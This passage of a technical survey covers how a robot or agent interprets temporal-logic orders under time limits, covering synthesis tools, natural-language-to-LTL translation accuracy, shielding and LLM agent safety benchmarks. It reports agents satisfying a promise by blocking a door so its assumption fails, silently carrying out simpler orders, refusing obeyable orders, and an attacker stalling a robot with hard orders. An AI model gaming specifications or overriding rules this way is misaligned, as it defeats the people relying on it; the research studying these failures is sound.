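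Faster solvers would shorten the delay. *Engineering an LTLf synthesis tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that solves the game while still building the automaton. It outperformed existing tools on the paper's benchmarks. There may be a trade-off with caching, since an agent that stops as soon as it has an answer may have only part of an automaton to store.

### Conflicts between goals

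The algorithm detects a conflict but does not resolve it, and the agent can keep following its old strategy in the meantime. Every benchmark has a simple strategy, such as always watering the plants, that achieves all its goals, so the experiments don't show how long it takes to detect a conflict.

Storing automata should also reduce the computation needed to try dropping different tasks. The agent has to build a new product and solve a new game for each combination of tasks, but it doesn't have to translate any formula again. *Managing an Agent's Changing Intentions Using LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2025) uses stored data in this way to revise strategies when an agent drops intentions as well as when it adopts them. *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management* (2026), by four of the five researchers who developed incremental synthesis, also studies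 agents with changing goals.

### Replacing the old instructions

Sometimes the new instructions are meant to replace the old ones. *Live synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2022) studies this case for ordinary LTL, so its method covers tasks that never end. In its example, a satellite relays data from base stations on Mars. One station fails and the satellite needs a new controller, but another station may still be waiting for instructions that the old controller was supposed to send.

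Live synthesis requires the new controller to fulfil duties that are already open, but the old specification creates no new ones. Suppose ward A has called, and staff reassign the robot to ward C before it has answered. The remaining standing task is F atA ∧ G(callA → F atA). Live synthesis keeps F atA and deletes the "always" part, so the robot answers the waiting call and ignores later ones from ward A. Few people would object to that reading of a reassignment. But the same rule deletes G ¬inTheatre if it was part of the old specification, so the hospital has to repeat its safety requirements in every update.

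The new controller can be designed for one known history or for every history the old controller could have produced. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete. Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger tested 21 updates in the 2021 version of the paper, and for 17 of them a single new controller would have worked no matter when the switch happened. Those 17 included all nine updates to robot tasks, each of which took less than a second.

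The other four show how an old duty can clash with new rules. Suppose the new specification allows the robot to visit ward A only after a call, and counts only calls that come after the update. If the robot still has an old call to ward A to answer, it must either leave that call unanswered or make a visit that the new rules forbid. In all four cases the switch was possible after some histories, so the operator may be able to wait for a better moment. An operator who can't choose the moment needs a controller that can switch at any time. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) requires that a drone be able to swap controllers from every state of the old one, and that it follow either the old specification or the new one at all times.

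### Planning one stretch at a time

Receding-horizon planning reduces the work by dividing the task into short stretches. The agent plans one stretch, carries it out, and then plans the next from wherever it has arrived. Suppose a robot has to travel down a corridor with 40 doors, each either open or shut. With 40 possible positions, the full game has 40 × 2⁴⁰ states, or about 44 trillion. A stretch with five doors and five positions has 5 × 2⁵ states, or 160.

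A series of successful short plans can still end in failure, for instance if the robot reaches the last stretch with an empty battery. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that, besides stating the goal, the designer must therefore divide the states into sets, order the sets by their progress towards the goal, and specify which set the agent should aim for from each. The designer also needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every short plan must preserve, such as "enough charge to reach the end of the corridor". If every short problem is realizable under these conditions, the agent will satisfy the whole specification.

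Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray (2010), in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning*, applied the method to a self-driving car in a city. They also added a response for when the real system does not match the model. In their example, the car coped when the environment violated one of its stated assumptions.

The method assumes that the goal stays the same from one stretch to the next. If a nurse sends the robot somewhere else, the old ordering of the sets may not lead to the new goal, and the old invariant may be wrong. Somebody then has to find new sets and a new invariant, and check the short problems again. Each check is small, but unless the hospital has prepared for that destination, the robot has to find the sets and the invariant itself while the nurse waits.

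## How reliable is fast translation from words to formulas?

Every method so far starts from a formula, but a nurse gives orders in words, and even a perfect solver cannot correct a mistranslation. If a program translates "answer every call from ward A" as callA → F atA, leaving out the "always" operator, the robot only has to answer a call made at the first step. Translation also has to finish before a realizability check can start, so it uses up some of the few seconds the nurse will wait.

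*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator that runs on the robot's own computer without a network connection and never asks the user for clarification. Most recent translators use a language model to write the formula piece by piece, but this one uses a much smaller neural network that only chooses among given answers.

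### Building a formula level by level

The translator starts with a single blank, which the network fills with either an operator or a proposition that the instruction mentions. An operator such as G adds one new blank, one such as "until" adds two, and a proposition adds none. The network fills all the blanks on one level in a single pass, so the standing task would take four passes.

| Pass | Formula so far |
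|---|---|
| 1 | G ? |
| 2 | G(? → ?) |
| 3 | G(callA → F ?) |
| 4 | G(callA → F atA) |

This process always produces a well-formed formula. The translator offers only propositions at the sixteenth level, or as soon as the formula could grow beyond 64 symbols, so the process stops after at most 16 passes.

For robots that receive more predictable instructions, Schön and colleagues built a faster version with a fixed list of questions, such as whether the instruction forbids a place and which one. The network produces all the answers in one pass, but the resulting formula can only combine patterns that the list covers.

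The translators were tested on a laptop and on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. A translation counted as correct if it was equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both. The sentences about colours come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Version | Correct | Seconds, laptop | Seconds, Raspberry Pi | Correct, best small language model | Correct, Claude Opus 5.5 |
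|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errands between numbered places | One pass | 80.0% | 0.055 | 0.87 | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| Sentences about colours, with formula structures absent from training | Level by level | 66.3% | 0.27 | 7.47 | 52.2% | 74.0% |
| Commands for a mine rover | One pass | 95.4% | 0.062 | 1.31 | 83.6% | 97.2% |

The small language models were trained on the same tasks and ran on the same machines, while Claude Opus 5.5 ran in a data centre. Even Opus got about a quarter of the sentences about colours wrong.

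The rover's score is probably higher than a hospital could expect. Its commands combine eleven families of patterns, all of which the question list covers by design, and a language model wrote the test phrasings. Only the level-by-level version can handle orders nobody planned for, and it got a third of its formulas wrong. Its accuracy also depended on extra training sentences that the researchers generated. Without them it scored 44.1%, and in the training run the researchers examined, 96% of its errors had the wrong arrangement of operators.

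### What happens at the limits

When the translator reaches a limit, it completes the formula with whatever propositions are available. An instruction to visit 22 rooms in any order needs 65 symbols (22 for "eventually", 22 for the rooms and 21 for "and"). Near the end of the formula, the translator would have to write atC instead of F atC, which requires the robot to be in room C at the first step. Losing a "not" would be worse. If a limit took effect just after the G in G ¬inTheatre, the translator could only write something like G inTheatre, which requires the robot to stay in the operating theatre forever.

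Schön and colleagues note that people rarely mean formulas 16 levels deep. But their algorithm returns only the formula, so the robot gets no warning when a limit has changed it.

The translator also needs each instruction to contain at least one proposition it knows. If a nurse says "stop what you're doing", the order mentions no ward, door or call, so the algorithm returns "true", a formula that every trace satisfies. The robot would therefore accept the order under any reading and carry on as before. Schön and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and say it only ensures that every output is well-formed. None of their test instructions has "true" as its correct translation, so their accuracy figures don't show how often this would happen in a hospital.

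A translator can also miss some of the propositions. In the errands test, a handwritten rule picked out the places and objects. Because of typing errors and inconsistent names, it missed at least one that the reference formula needed in 1.8% of the instructions. The translator then has to build the formula without the missing place or object.

### Formulas that pass every quick test

A program can test whether a formula is trivial, which catches the formula "true", and whether it is satisfiable. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) applied both tests to their translator's output. Of all the formulas, 93.7% were well-formed, and 86.2% were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial. Only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference, so at least 58% were well-formed and passed both tests but were not equivalent to it.

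Methods that improve a formula's grammar can still leave its meaning wrong. In *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), adding grammar constraints and relevant examples to Mistral-7B, a small language model, raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share of correct ones only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

### Comparing two formulas can take too long

Two formulas are equivalent if each is at least as strong as the other, so a program can check equivalence by running the earlier strength test in both directions. This problem is PSPACE-complete. It is usually manageable for short orders, and Schön and colleagues compared thousands of pairs using the Spot library, but it may not be manageable for larger specifications.

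In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt and colleagues also wrote English descriptions of 57 competition specifications, the largest from each family, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate them into formulas. The model got up to three attempts, with feedback on its syntax. The researchers then used Spot to compare each translation with the original, limiting each comparison to 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory.

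| Result | Average number out of 57, over three runs |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 9.3 |
| Proved different | 8.7 |
| Still ill-formed after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Comparison ran out of time | 26.3 |

The comparison failed to finish for 59% of the well-formed translations, so the experiment shows only that between 16% and 62% of the translations were equivalent to the original. A translation that differs from the original is not always bad, since an English description can have several reasonable meanings. Schmitt and colleagues also found that when the model repaired the syntax, it could change the meaning, because its repairs focused on the grammar.

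They then had the model write programs from its own translations. On average, 33.7 programs provably satisfied the translated formula, but only 25.7 of those also provably satisfied the original. For the other eight, a robot with only the translation would have had a proof that its program satisfied the formula, but the program had not been shown to do what the description asked. Writing the program directly from the English worked slightly better, with 31.7 programs satisfying the original compared with 30.0 when the model translated first, but it leaves the robot with no formula to check its program against.

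Some researchers avoid the slow comparison by asking another language model whether two formulas mean the same thing. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) does this for a logic about what groups of agents can achieve, partly because comparing formulas exactly in that logic takes a lot of computation. This is faster, but it replaces a proof with a judgement that may be wrong.

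A robot on a ward has no reference formula to check its translation against, but it could translate the order twice, using different methods, and compare the results. Schön and colleagues used a similar check to clean their training data. They kept a paraphrase only if a separate call to the language model translated it back into an equivalent formula, and 7,488 of 7,780 passed. Agreement is some evidence that a translation is right, but both methods can make the same mistake.

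### Linking words to the right objects

A formula can have the right logical structure but name the wrong objects, which can send a robot to the wrong place. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured the two kinds of error separately in *GinSign*. In their warehouse test, an earlier translator called Lang2LTL got the structure right every time, but only 38.8% of its complete formulas were correct because it often chose the wrong objects. The instructions and the warehouse system used different names for the same items, such as "bookbag" in an instruction and "backpack" in the system.

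GinSign first chooses the action from a list of four to seven, then considers only the kinds of object that action needs. In the warehouse setting, 95.0% of the complete formulas were correct, compared with 93.4% in search and rescue and 98.3% in traffic lights.

English and colleagues assume a list of names that doesn't change while the program runs, but a hospital's list would change with every new patient. They also report that ambiguous names remain difficult. A name linked to the wrong thing is hard to detect, because a formula that confuses two wards can still be satisfiable, non-trivial and even realizable.

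### What a correctness guarantee covers

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose a target rate of correct translations, such as 95%. It builds the formula one symbol at a time, querying GPT-4o ten times for each symbol and counting how often each answer occurs.

To decide which answers to trust, the program needs examples with known formulas, and the researchers used 200. For each example, they recorded the lowest frequency with which either GPT-4o or a second model, DeepSeek v3, produced the correct symbol at any step. They ranked these 200 frequencies from highest to lowest and, for a target of 95%, used the 191st as the threshold. For a new instruction from the same source, there is then at least a 95% probability that every correct symbol reaches the threshold.

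At each step, the program proceeds as follows:

- If only one of GPT-4o's answers reaches the threshold, the program uses it.
- If several do, it queries DeepSeek v3 in the same way and keeps the answers that reach the threshold for both models. If one is left, it uses that.
- If several are still left, it asks a person to choose.
- If none is left, or the person sees that the correct answer is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

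The guarantee applies to the average over many instructions, so it would still hold if all the failures were emergency orders, as long as those made up less than 5% of the total. It also assumes that new instructions come from the same distribution as the examples, and that a person who is asked picks the correct answer whenever it is available.

The researchers tested the first assumption by calibrating the program on delivery tasks and then giving it other kinds of task, such as relaying messages and greeting visitors.

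| Target | Correct, deliveries | Deliveries that needed a person | Correct, other tasks | Other tasks that needed a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

With a target of 99%, failures rose from under 1% to 15.5% when the program moved to unfamiliar tasks, while the share of instructions it referred to a person rose only from 4% to 6%. So it mostly didn't ask for the extra help it needed. The program is also slow for a robot when a nurse is waiting. Brackets and the end of the formula count as symbols, so translating G(callA → F atA) takes about 80 queries.

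"Correct" here means correct according to whoever wrote the reference formulas. One instruction tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass. This could mean that the delivery may happen at any time, or only after the robot has reached street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first meaning and counted the second as an error. They point out that the guarantee may fail if the person who prepares the examples understands such phrases differently from the robot's user.

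Reference formulas can also contain mistakes. The paper translates "Never pick up crate 8" as G ¬crate_8. Under its naming rules, crate_8 is true when the robot is near the crate, and p_crate_8 is true when the robot picks it up. The formula therefore forbids the robot from going near the crate.

### Can people check the formula?

An obvious safeguard is to ask someone to check the formula. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues investigated how well people understand LTL. They had the idea after a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL.

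In the first round, 90 students wrote and answered questions, which the researchers used to design three further surveys. Most of the formulas were short and described a panel with three lights.

| Group | People | Wrong when turning English into LTL | Wrong when turning LTL into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers who had used or studied LTL, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
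| Students explaining their reasoning aloud, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". When reading formulas, people made the reverse error of treating a formula about the first step as if it applied at every step. Someone with this misconception would approve callA → F atA as a translation of "answer every call from ward A".

When reading formulas, students had the most trouble with the operator "until". Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 thought that φ U ψ could be true even if ψ never happened. They would read inCorridor U doorOpen as "stay in the corridor unless the door opens".

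The students all took the same course at one university, and none of them could use a solver to test their answers. Nurses would presumably do worse than people who had studied the logic.

Confirming a formula may be even harder than explaining it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of formulas would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL. On average, people were right 45% of the time. They tended to say yes, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. A hospital that asks staff to confirm formulas needs them to catch the invalid ones.

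People seem to do better at judging single runs. When Greenman and colleagues asked whether a run satisfied a formula, about 12% of the 2021 students' answers and 3% of the researchers' showed a misconception. This gives some support to the earlier suggestion to show the nurse a run instead of a formula.

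## What goes wrong when interpretation is cut short?

Even with the right formula, the robot may have to answer the nurse before it knows whether it can obey. It can then go wrong in several ways.

| Mistake | Typical cause | Who bears the cost | Does it show at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an order it could obey | The search stopped early, and the robot treated "unknown" as "no" | The nurse who gave the order | The refusal does, but not that it was a mistake |
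| Accepting an order it will fail in a rare situation | The robot tested only a sample of runs | Whoever depends on the robot when that situation arises | No |
| Dropping a standing task it could have kept | The check of both tasks together did not finish | Ward A | Not until ward A calls |
| Silently carrying out a simpler order | The robot left out a condition it had no time to work through | The nurse, or the people the condition protects | Usually not |
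| Complying by making an assumption false | The search accepted the first strategy that satisfied the formula | The nurse, and everyone else who uses the door | No, because the robot seems to be waiting |

In the earlier example with calls from both wards, a robot that only has time to look for strategies with a ten-step deadline would refuse an order it could obey. Other shortcuts can have the same effect. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, tested one on a robot that shares a maze with a moving obstacle. The shortcut considered only one assumption about the obstacle for each of the robot's goals. In mazes 25 and 63 cells wide, it found no strategy, although the full algorithm did. The shortcut was also slower, taking 6 and 101 seconds compared with 4 and 32 for the full algorithm.

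If the robot tests only a few runs, it can accept too much, as with the earlier door that rarely jams. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used five runs per task in *SENTINEL* to test the safety of household robots controlled by language models. They acknowledge that such a test can miss violations and gives no guarantee. A failure that occurs in one run in twenty would go unseen in five runs about 77% of the time.

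The robot may also drop a task unnecessarily. If it runs out of time to check whether it can visit ward B and still answer ward A, it may stop answering ward A to be sure of making the visit. When the door keeps reopening, the three-state strategy described at the start would let it do both.

Suppose the nurse says, "Take the linen to ward B, but stay out of the corridor while the alarm is ringing." The robot can plan the delivery at once but has no time to work out what the alarm might do, so it just delivers the linen. The nurse sees the linen arrive and has no reason to suspect anything. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) calls this result "Unsafe Success", meaning the agent completes the task by breaking a rule.

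### The same missing answer under different readings

Suppose the robot knows it can visit ward B without breaking a safety requirement, but doesn't know whether it can also keep answering ward A. Under the strictest reading, it may accept the instruction only if it can do both, so it has to refuse. Under the "drop everything" reading, it already knows enough to accept, so it goes to ward B and abandons ward A.

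| Reading | If the tasks are compatible | If they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every task | Refuses an order it could obey | Refuses correctly |
| Drop as few tasks as possible | Drops a task it could have kept | Drops the task correctly |
| Drop everything | Drops a task it could have kept | Drops the task correctly |

The same unfinished search harms the nurse under one reading and ward A under the others. Taken literally, "drop everything" releases the robot from ward A whatever the search finds, so searching longer would not help ward A. But a nurse who says this in an emergency probably doesn't mind if the robot keeps tasks that don't interfere with the emergency, and the robot has to finish the search to know which tasks those are.

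A robot that checks ten standing tasks one at a time drops any task whose check times out. The tasks it keeps are still compatible, because it keeps a task only if the check succeeds. A timeout occasionally helps. In the earlier battery example, a timeout on the pharmacy delivery would have let the robot keep the two ward deliveries instead.

If the robot hasn't even established that the order is compatible with its safety requirements, it can't safely accept under any reading.

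### Keeping a promise by blocking the door

Suppose the door of ward B opens into the corridor, and a sensor keeps it shut while anything is standing in front of it. The robot has promised to reach ward B if the door keeps opening:

GF doorOpen → F atB.

The robot can satisfy this formula by parking in front of the door so that it never opens. A model checker would confirm that the strategy is correct, although the robot never enters ward B and blocks everyone else from entering.

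The logic allows this because an implication is true whenever its left side is false, no matter who made it false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. The paper contrasts the ordinary implication with a ranking that rewards cooperation, whose numbers indicate only order.

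| Outcome | Value under the implication | Value under the cooperative ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The door keeps opening and the robot reaches B | 1 | 1 |
| The door stops opening, but the robot reaches B | 1 | 0.75 |
| The door keeps opening, but the robot never reaches B | 0 | 0.25 |
| The door stops opening and the robot never reaches B | 1 | 0 |

Blocking the door leads to the last outcome, which is as good as any under the implication and the worst under the other ranking.

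The strict reading of GR(1) specifications, described earlier, does not prevent this. The robot must still follow its step rules, but reaching ward B is a goal, which it must meet only if the assumption holds.

An exact solver with unlimited time can also return a blocking strategy. A deadline makes this more likely because blocking strategies are often easier to find. Parking in front of the door, for example, needs only one memory state, so a search that tries the smallest strategies first finds it immediately.

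Majumdar and colleagues found that a standard GR(1) tool does produce such strategies. In their smallest maze, a robot must keep visiting two corners, and the obstacle is another robot that must keep visiting the other two. Both have to pass through the same middle cells. The tool had the robot wait until the obstacle moved to the upper part of the maze, then enter the obstacle's lower corner and stay there forever. Because the obstacle could no longer reach one of its goals, the robot no longer had to reach its own.

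### What the repairs cost

In their survey, Bloem and colleagues set four goals for a good system. It should be correct, do its best even after an assumption fails, keep trying when success isn't guaranteed, and help the environment meet the assumptions. They reviewed eleven approaches and concluded that none achieves all four, so they compared repairs without choosing one.

One of these repairs is to swap the roles and check whether the environment can ensure the assumption whatever the robot does. If it can, the robot has no strategy that forces the assumption to be false. This requires a second realizability check, and the condition is hard to meet. The hospital door fails it because a robot could block the door, even though many strategies would not interfere with it. Another approach is to design the robot and its environment together, so that each still works if the other changes in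 ways its own specification allows. The hospital would then have to specify goals for both the door and the staff.

Three of the survey's researchers later proposed a fix. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks strategies by how well they serve both the assumptions and the goals. At best, the robot can ensure that it reaches ward B and that the door keeps opening. Failing that, it may be able to reach ward B whenever the door keeps opening, while always leaving the door able to open. If it can't guarantee that, it can at least keep it possible for both to happen. The algorithm finds a strategy at the highest level available, and the strategy can move up a level if the environment is helpful. But the algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, like ordinary LTL synthesis, so it doesn't help a robot that has already run out of time.

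Majumdar and colleagues' fix takes less computation but covers only GR(1). It requires that at every point in a run, the environment still has some way to meet its recurring assumptions. A robot that parks in front of the door forever violates this condition. The condition concerns what could happen, like "always keep it possible to return to the charger", which LTL cannot express, so the hospital can't add it to the robot's formula. Majumdar and colleagues instead changed the algorithm, adding a fourth nested computation to the three in GR(1).

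| Maze, columns × rows | Goals per player | Standard algorithm | Algorithm that forbids blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

All the standard algorithm's strategies in this table block the obstacle. Both algorithms have a theoretical bound of the same order on the number of set operations, but the new one was about ten times slower in these mazes. Part of the slowdown comes from the algorithm itself. When the researchers changed the rules so that the robot could not block the obstacle, the new algorithm still took 163 seconds on the maze with 20 goals, compared with 37 seconds for the standard one.

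The condition also requires only that there be some way for the environment to meet the assumptions made about it, even if the environment can't use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that has to go back to recharge before it can continue, but the robot's strategy leaves only the way forward open. Similarly, the hospital robot could step aside long enough for the door to open, but not long enough for a porter to get a bed through.

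Designers can look for some of these problems in advance. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes how to compute the positions from which a system can make its safety assumptions false, such as "the door never opens while the alarm is ringing". The method wouldn't cover GF doorOpen, because that is not a safety assumption.

Requiring the robot to stop at some point removes the benefit of blocking, but it also prevents the robot from using assumptions like GF doorOpen, as De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues show in *Synthesis with Mandatory Stop Actions*. The robot would have to refuse the visit to ward B, because the door might stay shut until after the robot stops.

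### How often do language models break temporal rules?

Many agents controlled by language models go from words to actions without checking whether an order is realizable. *LTLCrit* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) relies on a model's guesses because finding the best plan exactly takes exponential time. The experiments below show how often such agents break rules, but they did not impose deadlines, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from haste.

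Zhan and colleagues tested agents at three stages. The models first translated safety rules into linear temporal logic, and the researchers checked whether each formula was equivalent to a reference. The models then wrote plans for household tasks, with the rules supplied as formulas. Finally, the agents carried out tasks in a simulator that models objects and distances, and a program checked the runs for rule violations.

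| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe runs | Runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of these models at translating rules and writing safe plans, yet only about a third of its runs were safe. Stronger models have come out since, but the gap between the stages is still informative.

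Failures of understanding were most common for rules about forbidden states. The older GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3% of rules about the order of events, but only 36.7% of rules such as "when the stove is on, keep paper away from it". Rules with a condition were harder than simple prohibitions.

Zhan and colleagues also report planning failures, in which models could translate an ordering rule correctly and still write a plan that broke it. Many of the safe plans also had little to do with the rules. GPT-5 wrote safe plans 68.0% of the time with no safety rules and 73.9% of the time when given the rules as formulas.

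A good plan can still fail when the robot carries it out. In 20 tasks that involved moving a lit candle, none of GPT-5's 100 runs was both safe and successful. In one, the program that controlled the robot's movements took the candle past a towel because its route planning did not account for fire. At this stage, adding the rules to the prompt reduced the share of runs that were both safe and successful for three of the four models tested with and without them.

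A language model is also a poor substitute for a formal check of these runs. Claude Opus 4.7 approved 95% of the safe runs, but in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs it missed the violation or identified the wrong one.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tests models' understanding by giving them a complete trace and asking only whether it satisfies a rule. This requires no planning, so poor planning cannot explain their errors. Accuracy fell as the relevant events got further apart, as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, and as each step contained more propositions.

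In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 household tasks with one to five safety rules in English, and only 56% of its runs were safe. They then added a program that translated the rules into linear temporal logic (LTL) and blocked any action that would violate the formulas. This raised the share of safe runs to 84% for rules about rooms and 94% for rules that also covered objects. When experts corrected the formulas, all runs were safe in both cases, so the remaining violations had come from mistranslation.

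None of GPT-4's runs on a real robot were safe when the robot had more than five rules in English. GPT-4 also attempted three tasks that contradicted the robot's rules when it ran without the program that blocked violations.

Models also plan less safely when they have to work out the steps themselves. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* tested eight models against rules written in linear temporal logic that the models were not shown. The models complied more often when the instructions laid out the steps than when the instructions gave only the goal. The models could therefore carry out safety checks, but often left them out of their own plans.

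### Orders that stall the robot

Some orders take so long to check that the robot can't do anything else. This can happen by accident as a hospital grows. In Majumdar and colleagues' mazes, the algorithm that forbids blocking took about 25 times as long when the number of rows and goals doubled.

Someone could also do this on purpose. The earlier order to remember trolley tags is short and sounds reasonable, but a solver that lists states would never finish it. If the robot handles orders one at a time and has no time limit, a single order like this would keep it from ever reaching the next one. With a time limit, the attacker would just have to keep repeating the order. The complexity results imply this danger, but the experiments above did not test it.

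An attacker could avoid suspicion by giving many easy orders instead. Each accepted task multiplies the size of the game, so the next genuine order may time out. Under the strictest reading, the robot would refuse that order, so the attacker would block other people's instructions without contradicting them.

If the robot drops tasks whenever a check times out, the attacker can instead make it stop answering ward A's calls. Even an order compatible with that task is enough if the robot can check it quickly alone but not together with the calls.

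An agent controlled by a language model would usually respond to a difficult order instead of getting stuck, but its response may be wrong. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two small, older models that could make transfers, some of which their rules prohibited. Mistral 7B obeyed the rules when requests were ordinary but violated them in 76% of cases when requests were ambiguous. Llama 3.1 violated them in 63% of cases when requests were ordinary, 85% when they were ambiguous and 82% when they were complex. When tested without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules, so a hospital that tested such an agent only by talking to it could miss the problem.

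## What should an agent do when time runs out?

The hospital's safety requirements, such as the rule against entering the operating theatre, stay the same from day to day, so the hospital can work out what they imply before the robot's first shift. A nurse's order arrives without warning and has to be checked while someone waits. If that check runs out of time, the robot can still identify which of its next actions are safe.

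### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used this idea to protect agents that learn by trial and reward. Their method has four steps:

1. A program translates the safety rules into a deterministic automaton.
2. Engineers describe the environment with a second automaton, a rough model of what can happen next.
3. The program combines the two into a game and stores its winning region, W.
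4. While the agent acts, a "shield" allows an action only if the next state is in W.

The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or it can let the agent choose and then replace the choice if it is unsafe. Either way, the agent only has to look up a stored result at each step.

The winning region matters because an agent can make a violation unavoidable before it breaks any rule. One of the paper's examples is a tank that must hold less than 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds at full flow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Shields for a simulated car and for robots on small grids took two seconds or less.

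The shield doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so a hospital robot could act on a language model's quick guess about an order and still keep out of the theatre. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Protecting standing tasks

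The same method can protect the robot's earlier commitments. When the robot accepted its standing task of answering ward A, its solver had to find a winning strategy and could also store the whole winning region. If the door of ward B may jam, that region contains the corridor and ward A but not ward B. Until the robot knows more, it can follow any new order as long as it stays out of ward B.

The region has to cover all the commitments together, because a robot with a low battery may be able to make either of two deliveries but not both.

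A robot with a standing task can also fail while staying in the winning region. It could circle the corridor forever without answering ward A's call, and it would remain in the region because it could still answer at every step. A deadline would fix this by turning the task into a safety requirement. Without a deadline, the robot can limit the length of any detour from its old strategy, then follow that strategy until it has answered ward A. It must not start another detour before then, or a series of short orders could keep ward A waiting forever.

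A wrong model causes a worse failure. The algorithm guarantees safety only in environments that fit the model, so it counts the game as won once the environment does something the model rules out. From then on, the shield as defined allows every action, including driving into the theatre. The strict reading of GR(1) had the same weakness. A hospital should instead have the robot stop and call for help when the environment violates the model, if stopping is safe. Alshiekh and colleagues regard some model as unavoidable. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies shields that use learned models.

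The region may also be too large to store, because the shield's size is the number of states in the rules multiplied by the number in the model. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) instead uses shields computed while the agent runs.

### What to do while the check is running

With its old strategy and a stored winning region, the robot has several options.

| Option | What it needs | Main risk |
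|---|---|---|
| Keep to the old strategy | Nothing new | The robot may break the new order, or miss its chance to carry it out |
| Comply provisionally | The stored winning region | The nurse may think the robot has accepted |
| Ask | Somebody who can answer | The question costs time and may not settle anything |
| Refuse with a reason | A reason, which may require a finished check | The robot may refuse an order it could obey |
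| Make a best effort | A finished computation, as hard as the original check | The robot may fail |

Keeping to the old strategy protects every earlier commitment, but it means temporarily refusing the new instruction. Suppose the nurse tells the robot, "Stay at B until released," and ward A calls a moment later. The old strategy sends the robot to ward A, so the robot breaks the order before deciding whether to accept it.

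Provisional compliance avoids this. We can call a step provisional if it keeps the robot in the stored winning region and leaves at least one trace on which the new order succeeds. The second condition is only a satisfiability question. If the order is to visit ward B and the door may jam, the robot can drive up to the door and wait outside until the check finishes, then either go in or turn back.

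If the robot is ordered to stay in ward B and the door is propped open, it should provisionally stay. Ward A's task has no deadline, so the robot can still do it later. But if the check never finishes, the robot stays forever and ward A never gets an answer, so provisional compliance needs a time limit as well.

A step can satisfy both conditions and still do harm that the formulas don't cover. If the robot takes the only linen trolley to ward B's door, it can bring the trolley back later, but another ward may need it now. The robot should also tell the nurse that it has not yet accepted the order, so she can send someone else.

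Asking works best when the nurse can answer the question. She probably cannot tell whether the two tasks are compatible, but she may know whether ward A can wait. The robot can ask her fewer questions by consulting another program first. When Sundarsingh and colleagues translated instructions into formulas, a second language model reduced the share of translations that needed a person's help from 36.5% to 4%.

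### Refusing with a reason

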